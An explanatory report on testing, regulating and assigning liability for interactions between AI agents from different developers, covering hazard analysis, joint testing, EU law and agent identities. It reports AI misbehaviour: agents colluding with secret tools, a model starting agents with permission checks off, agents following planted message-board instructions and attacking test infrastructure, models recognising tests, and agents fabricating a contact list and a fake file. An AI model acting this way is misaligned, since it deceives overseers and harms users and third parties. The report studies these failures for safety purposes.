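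An earlier version of the paper has an example closer to fragmented development, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues give each country 6 points if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is best if the other system waits, and acting is best if it acts, so the outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do. A test with the other system switched off would not show this dependence. With these numbers, a system should wait unless it puts the chance that the other will act above two thirds.

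### A hazard analysis of a pump and a monitor

Engineers can look for harmful interactions before a joint test. Nancy Leveson, who had criticised Perrow's theory of accidents, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, then work out why a system might give them.

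A patient recovering from surgery might press a button to get morphine from an infusion pump. Too much morphine can slow or stop breathing. A monitor from another manufacturer measures the patient's breathing rate and blood oxygen. The hospital connects the two through a safety controller, a program that reads the monitor and can stop the pump.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent: death or brain damage from lack of oxygen, and severe pain that the drug should have relieved. They then list the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the pump delivering morphine to a patient who is breathing too slowly, or withholding it from a patient who could safely have it.

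Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The nurse sets the dose and the alarm limits. The monitor sends readings to the controller, which can send a stop command to the pump. At this stage the analysts might notice that the pump never confirms that it has stopped.

They then check four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the stop command, these might be:

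| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| **Missing when needed** | The controller lets the pump run although breathing has slowed |
| **Given when harmful** | The controller stops the pump because a sensor slipped off the patient's finger |
| **Wrong time or order** | The controller stops the pump too late to prevent an overdose |
| **Wrong duration** | The controller lets the pump restart after a single normal reading |

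The last step is to find causes. Suppose the monitor averages blood oxygen over 15 seconds to smooth out errors and sends a reading every 30 seconds, and the controller waits for two low readings in a row. After a sudden drop, the average may take 15 seconds to fall below the limit. The first low reading may then take another 30 seconds to arrive, and the second 30 more. The pump could keep running for 75 seconds, even though each delay had a sensible purpose. A lost network connection could also be the cause, because the stop command would never reach the pump.

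One remedy is for the controller to give the pump permission to run for only, say, 30 seconds at a time. If the connection breaks, the pump stops when its permission expires. But this makes the second hazard worse, because a faulty network could leave a patient in pain. The hospital may therefore also want an alarm that calls a nurse.

The analysts don't need either maker's source code for this, but they do need to know how old a reading can be, what the monitor sends when the sensor falls off, and what the pump does when messages stop. Standards for medical devices can make these details easier to get. The IEEE 11073 family gives devices from different makers a common way to exchange readings, alarms and commands, and ANSI/AAMI/UL 2800-1 covers the safety of connected medical systems. A common format can stop a controller from confusing two units of measurement, but doctors still have to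 decide how slow a patient's breathing must be before the pump stops.

STPA lists possible failures but does not estimate how likely they are, and the list depends on the analysts' knowledge and imagination. The method is also easier to apply to a pump with a few commands than to an AI agent that can write its own programs. For an agent, the analysts could start with the actions its permissions allow, such as deleting files, making payments or installing software.

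### Ways to test systems together

The tests a company can run depend on who controls the other systems. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe three situations: one organisation runs all the agents, several organisations connect their agents under shared rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no common authority. An organisation that runs all the agents can test them together at any time, and several organisations can agree on a joint test. In an open environment such as the internet, however, a company may not know whose agents its own will meet, so it has to test with substitutes for them. Even an agent built to serve human customers may meet agents that some customers send in their place.

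The main methods find different problems and ask different things of rival companies:

| Method | What it can find | Main cost | What it needs from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint simulation** | Loops, deadlocks and clashes in situations that engineers can model | A realistic model and many runs | Remote access to their systems, or a good imitation |
| **Shared test environment** | Mismatches between real products | A neutral operator and staff time | Working products and agreed rules on publishing results |
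| **Staged release** | Clashes with systems already in use | Delay, and some risk to the first users | Little at first, but prompt reports of problems |
| **Live monitoring** | Failures that nobody predicted | Computing, staff and loss of privacy | Records that investigators can match with the company's own |

Simulation is safe and repeatable, but testing many combinations is expensive. If one run costs $2, a thousand runs of each of the 190 pairs among 20 systems cost $380,000, and a thousand runs of every group of three cost $2.28 million. Companies can protect their models by offering remote access, which lets a tester send a situation and receive a response without seeing how the model works.

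Outside researchers already use simulations to test interacting agents. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested 12 models, some of them proprietary, in a game of deception and a game about managing a shared resource. They offered agents secret tools for colluding and explicitly described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. Agents still chose to collude when it gave them an advantage. The games were designed to tempt agents to collude, so the results do not show how often agents would do so in ordinary business. However, a test of one agent alone could not have revealed this behaviour.

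Shared test environments can use the real products instead of simulations. Makers of health software have long met at Connectathons to check whether their products can exchange data. They have a commercial reason to take part, because hospitals want products that connect. AI companies may be more reluctant if a test could expose a weakness to a rival. A neutral operator could reduce that worry by giving the details only to the companies involved and publishing whether the combination passed.

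Staged release works well for problems that one updated system can cause by itself, as in the CrowdStrike failure, but much less well for problems that require more than one updated system. As with messaging equipment in cars, the first users rarely meet each other. If 1% of cars have the new software, only one in 10,000 meetings between cars involves two updated cars. A small release can also hide problems that appear only at scale. In the earlier example of 100,000 home batteries that all start charging at the same price, a trial in 1% of homes would add a harmless 5 megawatts to demand instead of 500.

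Live monitoring can catch what the other methods miss, but only after something has started to go wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company caught very rare cases of the model starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". But each company mainly sees its own agents, which limits what it can learn about a failure that also involves another company's agents.

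### What AI developers tested in 2026

AI developers published very few tests of interacting agents before the autumn of 2026. In late August, Anderson found only two examples in system cards: the Vending Bench Arena business contest and, in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, a set of basic tests of group abilities. Anderson concluded that current evaluations failed to measure what groups of agents can do or how they tend to behave.

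Two system cards published within days of that review added more information. On 1 September, Anthropic compared single Fable 5.1 agents with teams on 166 programming tasks. Each task was to rebuild a program from its documentation and a version the agents could run but not read. A team of five reached the same intermediate score as a single agent in half the time, but at a higher cost. These tests measured the teams' performance, not their safety, and every team used the same model. The card's table of contents lists no safety test of interacting agents.

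On 3 September, OpenAI published tests for unwanted communication between agents. It had developed the tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In one test, it gave an agent a web-browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where planted messages told the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

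OpenAI also examined the reasoning the models wrote while working on hard cybersecurity problems. In 43% of a sample of runs, Sol speculated about other agents and whether it could contact them. Astra did so in less than 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%.

These are safety tests, so they are an advance on what Anderson found in August. But the message board contained fixed text, not live agents that could reply, bargain or change tactics. OpenAI said it was still developing such tests. It also said that none of its measurements covered agents working for the same user in its coding tool, although it had seen such agents communicate. Neither OpenAI's tests nor Anthropic's team tests put agents from rival developers together.

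Astra's perfect score on the message board may also overstate its safety. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, points out that Astra improved most on tests that resembled the Hugging Face incident. In a test that tempted agents to attack the test's own infrastructure, the rate of attacks fell from 55.4% to zero. In realistic office tasks, the post says the improvement was only two- to threefold. It argues that OpenAI had fixed known failures but not their cause.

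The evidence is mixed. The office figure matches OpenAI's results for agents told when to ask for approval, whose rate of harmful outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. For agents without that guidance, it fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. Some office failures may be honest mistakes, since OpenAI deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target the infrastructure test, and that a score of zero does not prove the model will behave well elsewhere.

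Another problem is that models can recognise tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass a joint test and still cause trouble once deployed.

### Are limits cheaper than tests?

Most of the 190 pairs will never cause trouble. If each of the 20 systems affects three others, only 30 pairs are coupled, and many of those will be harmless. Limits on speed, permissions and coupling may protect people with less effort than testing every combination. These limits can also work when an agent interacts with a system that nobody has tested.

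In the advertising example, if the firm limited permissions so that neither agent could override the manager, each could only wait or scrap its campaign, and waiting would be better for both. The firm would not need a joint test to discover this.

Companies can also control how agents pass work to each other. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent can see that the airport and class are missing and ask for them. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which miscoordination between agents accounted for about a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

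Reid and colleagues also found from conversations with companies that few organisations had deliberately connected agents from different parts of their business by mid-2026. Customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks and passed work on in a single step. Exhaustive joint testing would be a poor use of money for many of these companies.

Limits have drawbacks, however. A narrow agent is less able to solve unusual problems, and a pump that stops too readily leaves patients in pain. Engineers may also need joint tests to find out where to set a limit. Some failures can occur within any reasonable limit. For example, two sellers' agents can keep prices high even if they can only set their own prices and change them slowly.

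A hospital could combine the two approaches. It could rule out pairs of systems that share no data, equipment or patients, limit how the remaining systems can affect each other, and save joint tests for pairs like the pump and the monitor, where a mistake could kill someone within minutes.

Protective limits can contribute to interaction failures. The data centres in Virginia disconnected from the electricity grid together because their backup systems allowed only a set number of voltage dips per minute. A joint simulation of the grid and the backup systems could have revealed the problem, but only if it had included several dips in quick succession.

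## Who is responsible for an interaction that no one owns?

A joint simulation of Virginia's electricity grid and its data centres would have needed someone with the authority to order it. In 2024 NERC's reliability standards covered the companies that run the grid, but not the data centres that buy power from it. Interactions between AI systems often have the same problem. Regulators and courts can hold each organisation responsible for its own system, but may find nobody responsible for what the systems do together.

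### Who regulates what

The United States and the European Union both divide authority mainly by sector:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical devices** | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before sale | Independent certifiers assess higher-risk devices, and national authorities supervise them |
| **Vehicles** | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards and orders recalls, while states regulate driving | National authorities approve each model under EU rules |
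| **Trading** | The SEC oversees shares and the CFTC oversees futures | National authorities apply common EU rules |
| **Armed forces** | The Defense Department sets its own rules | Each country sets its own rules |

A regulator can usually act when both systems are in its sector. If two companies' robotaxis kept colliding, NHTSA could investigate both. But it can order a recall only if it finds that a particular company's cars have a safety defect or violate a safety standard. If each car is safe except when it meets the other, the agency may have to write a new standard, which can take years.

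Responsibility is less clear when the systems belong to different sectors. NHTSA regulates robotaxis, but state and city rules generally govern the delivery robots they meet at crossings. The FDA has no authority over billing disputes between hospitals and insurers, because federal law excludes billing software from its definition of a medical device. Regulation is divided even within finance. The flash crash of 2010 spread from futures to shares, so the CFTC and the SEC had to investigate it together.

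### How a court might divide the blame

An injured person can sue even if no regulator acts. Suppose a driverless taxi and a delivery robot have each passed their own company's tests. The taxi turns right while the robot waits at the kerb. The taxi's software predicts that the robot will stay there, and the robot's software predicts that the taxi will give way. The taxi hits the robot and pushes it into a pedestrian, whose injuries cost $100,000.

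The pedestrian's lawyers would probably argue that both machines had defective designs. In much of the United States, they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For example, the taxi could have slowed near anything able to move by itself, and the robot could have flashed a light before leaving the kerb. The lawyers could also claim negligence, arguing that careful companies would have tested the two machines together. Each company would reply that its machine behaved reasonably and that the other caused the accident.

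Responsibility would depend heavily on whether the companies should have expected the encounter. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the work of Hammond and colleagues, lists this as an unsettled legal question, along with which agent is mainly accountable and how to split liability among several. A taxi company could hardly call delivery robots unforeseeable in a district where dozens cross the road every day. It would have a better defence if the maker had changed the robot's behaviour overnight without telling anyone.

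*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts treat an AI agent's log as the main evidence of where its behaviour departed from what it was authorised to do. That proposal concerns one agent working with a person, but the pedestrian's lawyers would need logs from two rival companies. If the machines' clocks differed by half a second, the logs might not show which machine moved first.

The amount the pedestrian recovers also depends on the rules for dividing damages. Suppose a jury awards $100,000 and assigns 60% of the blame to the taxi company and 40% to the robot company, which has gone bankrupt. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the pedestrian gets $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the full $100,000 from the taxi company, which must then try to recover $40,000 from the robot company.

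*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) recommends joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause a single, indivisible harm. The recommendation is based on experiments in which mock jurors shifted some of the blame from AI systems to their users. If those users cannot pay, the victim loses money. The paper cites Nevada and Oregon as a precedent, since both states generally limit careless defendants to their own shares of the damages but make exceptions for some environmental harm. It acknowledges that the change might slow the deployment of AI.

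This recommendation would not help the pedestrian if both companies had taken reasonable care. Reid and colleagues point out that some harm results from many individually reasonable actions, so there is no decisive contributor to sue. Shapira and colleagues describe the lack of established legal doctrine for autonomous agents' failures as an open problem. Besides product liability, they suggest unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it gained unfairly at others' expense. That would do little for the pedestrian, but it might suit customers who overpaid because sellers' agents kept prices high.

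The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, does not require victims to prove carelessness, and allows joint and several liability. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that customers are likely to use with it. This test fits a hospital's infusion pump and its connected monitor, but it fits the taxi and the robot less well because nobody uses them together.

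### Does the EU AI Act cover interactions?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many sectors but addresses interactions between systems only through duties on each provider. Providers of high-risk systems must make them as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, and must document how their products interact with other AI systems. Two providers could both meet these duties without ever testing their products together, and the Act makes neither of them responsible for the combination.

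Many systems also fall outside these duties. The Act excludes military AI, leaves cars mostly to vehicle approval law, and does not list share trading as a high-risk use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Even providers of high-risk systems do not have to comply yet. In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to a delay until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

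Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) calls the code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interacting agents. But the code applies to the companies that supply the models, not to a hospital or shop that connects agents built on them. European standards bodies are working on standards to replace the code by 2027.

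Enforcement is divided as well. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the EU's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. If a French shop's agent and a German supplier's agent caused harm together, two national authorities and the AI Office might each have part of the case. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division and could delay intervention.

The United States had no comparable general AI law in December 2026.

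### Sector regulators or a cross-sector body?

The first argument for sector regulators is their expertise. A medical regulator understands how quickly morphine can stop a patient's breathing. Aviation authorities could decide whether pilots should obey TCAS or a controller because they understood both. Sector regulators have also spent decades revising their rules after accidents, and companies know which one they answer to. A general AI regulator would have to hire the same experts or defer to the agencies that employ them.

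Supporters of cross-sector oversight point to duplicated rules and gaps between regulators. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini (2026) describes how the provider of an AI agent may have to comply at the same time with the AI Act, the rules of its own sector, and laws on privacy, cybersecurity, online platforms, data and product liability. A cross-sector authority could merge some of the twelve steps in Nannini's compliance plan, but it could also add another.

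A third problem is that regulators have no shared record of incidents. Fixing this does not require a new regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air, sea, road and rail accidents and can demand records from everyone involved. It makes recommendations but does not approve vehicles or write safety rules. A similar body for AI could examine both companies' logs and leave the remedies to the sector regulators. This is easier to justify than a new authority that must approve every product, because there is no publicly documented case of a harmful clash between AI systems from different sectors.

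### One coffee order in three settings

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues ask who can act in each of their three settings, or tiers: one organisation in charge ("singular governance"), rules shared by several organisations ("federated governance") and no common authority ("open environments").

One of their examples, a coffee order, shows how each tier has less control than the one before. Suppose a hotel's agent sends an order with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026, meaning 18 bags on 7 March. The supplier's agent interprets this as 18 crates on 3 July.

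If the hotel company also owns the warehouse that supplies the coffee, it runs both agents. It can test them together, define every term, and cancel the order when someone notices the mistake.

If the supplier is another company and the two trade through an online marketplace, the hotel can no longer change the supplier's agent or inspect its records. The marketplace's rules can partly make up for this by defining "quantity", requiring joint tests and allowing a few days for cancellation.

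If the hotel's agent instead finds the supplier on the open internet, no common rules protect the hotel, and the hotel may not know who runs the other agent. The supplier's good reputation might not help, because one dishonest seller could register many identities and have them praise each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person.

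| What the hotel can do | It runs both agents | Marketplace with common rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit its own agent** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Change the supplier's agent** | Yes | No | No |
| **Fix the meaning of "quantity"** | Yes | If the rules define it | Only if the supplier agrees |
| **Test the agents together** | Yes | If the rules require it | Only with a substitute for the supplier's agent |
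| **See both agents' records** | Yes | If the marketplace keeps a shared log | No |
| **Cancel a mistaken order** | Yes | Within the agreed period | By persuasion or a lawsuit |

The hotel can limit its own agent in every setting, for example by requiring a person to approve any order above $500. But the agent has to check its limit at the right moment. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on computer equipment, then cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

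People with full authority over a group of agents may still not use it in time. In 2025 the nonprofit Sage ran an experiment, AI Village, in which agents from several developers planned an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude agent to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a convincing name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, before a person stopped the search.

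Reid and colleagues based their framework on published research and conversations with businesses. They did not measure how well each control works, and they make no policy recommendations. Their analysis is most useful for showing that a company can lose most of its safeguards by letting an agent deal with strangers, even if the agent does not change.

### Agent identities and the 2026 memo

Some proposals would restore part of this control. In early 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a workshop in Paris with 40 experts. In the resulting memo, the foundation calls for standard identities for agents and registries of AI models, so that investigators can trace an action to someone accountable. It also proposes testing agents together, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and a way to report incidents before they spread.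 Liability rules, insurance and public purchasing standards would give companies a reason to take part.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) announced a follow-up seminar in September on who should carry out each of the memo's proposals. Insurers could start charging more for untested combinations without waiting for anyone else, but a registry is of little use unless most developers join.

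Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare agent identities to the signals that ships broadcast to show who and where they are. The newsletter AI Frontiers suggests stricter requirements for more consequential actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. With agent identities, the hotel in the coffee example would know whom to call about the 18 crates, but the mistake would still have happened.

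*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" that arises when AI agents deal with each other. For each action, a court needs to know which legal person the agent acted for, whether it had authority, and who is liable for any loss. The paper argues that existing technical protocols and legal processes don't resolve any of these questions as fast as agents act.

Payment systems have begun to address some of these questions. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and shows the seller and the banks that an agent made the purchase. No equivalent exists for agents in general. The technical standards for digital identities are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues such identities to agents. Websites had a similar problem until a nonprofit, Let's Encrypt,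 began giving out free certificates that browsers can check. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could do the same for agents, but none has taken on the task.

### What a shared message format leaves open

Agents from different developers also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in 2024, connects AI systems to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in 2025, lets agents describe their abilities and pass tasks to each other.

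A shared format can ensure that both coffee agents look for the quantity in the same place and read it as a number. It doesn't settle whether the number refers to bags or crates, but the two companies can do that by agreeing on definitions.

Formats and definitions don't settle whose goal prevails. Even if both agents understand that the order is for 18 bags, the hotel still wants to pay less and the supplier still wants to charge more. The protocol can carry their offers, but it includes no rule for choosing between them.

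*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes more ambitious tools, including ways to enforce agents' commitments to each other, and "rollbacks" that void or undo their actions. These would make agreements more reliable, but the agents must first reach one. When they cannot, the outcome has to come from a contract, a law or a person's decision.

Standards bodies are working mainly on communication, identity and security. The US standards agency, NIST, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to help agents work together securely, but its AI standards are voluntary. The Singapore AI Safety Institute includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents. Reid and colleagues warn that customers' agents would still be unable to work together if their suppliers adopted different standards or applied the same one differently.

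### Could developers coordinate without a law?

Developers have already agreed on some standards without a law requiring it. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to external tools, even though the three companies are rivals. Nobody had to force them, because each company gains when its models can use more tools.

Agreement is harder when each option favours a different company. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to two friends who would rather go to a concert together than alone but prefer different composers. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose a rule for settling disputes between their agents. If both choose A's rule, A gains 5 and B gains 3. If both choose B's rule, A gains 3 and B gains 5. If they choose different rules, neither gains anything.

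If A commits to its rule first, B does best to follow. But in a close race, each company may build in its own rule before it knows what the other has chosen. If they expect to choose again with every new product, B also has a reason to hold out. B loses 3 now by refusing A's rule, but if A then gives in, B gains an extra 2 each time and comes out ahead after two more rounds. This simple model assumes that both developers understand the problem and can reach an agreement without expense or effort. With AI powerful enough to start a catastrophic conflict, both sides would also have far more reason to compromise than two companies arguing over coffee.

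Developers may have little reason to coordinate when a failure harms other people rather than themselves, as when sellers' agents collude against customers. Joint tests can also expose trade secrets, and Gilbert + Tobin notes that governments may have to intervene to overcome such commercial concerns. A company could also face legal risk for stopping a failure. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection a company would have if it halted a service that many others depend on.

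The most prominent recent attempt at voluntary coordination is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed in November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and to consider a special mechanism for international cooperation. Policymakers also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

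These promises address real gaps, but they are vague. The planned safety evaluations focus on malicious use and loss of control, not on how different companies' systems affect each other. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If an OpenAI agent and a Google agent caused harm together, only OpenAI has promised under the Call to help share alerts about it.
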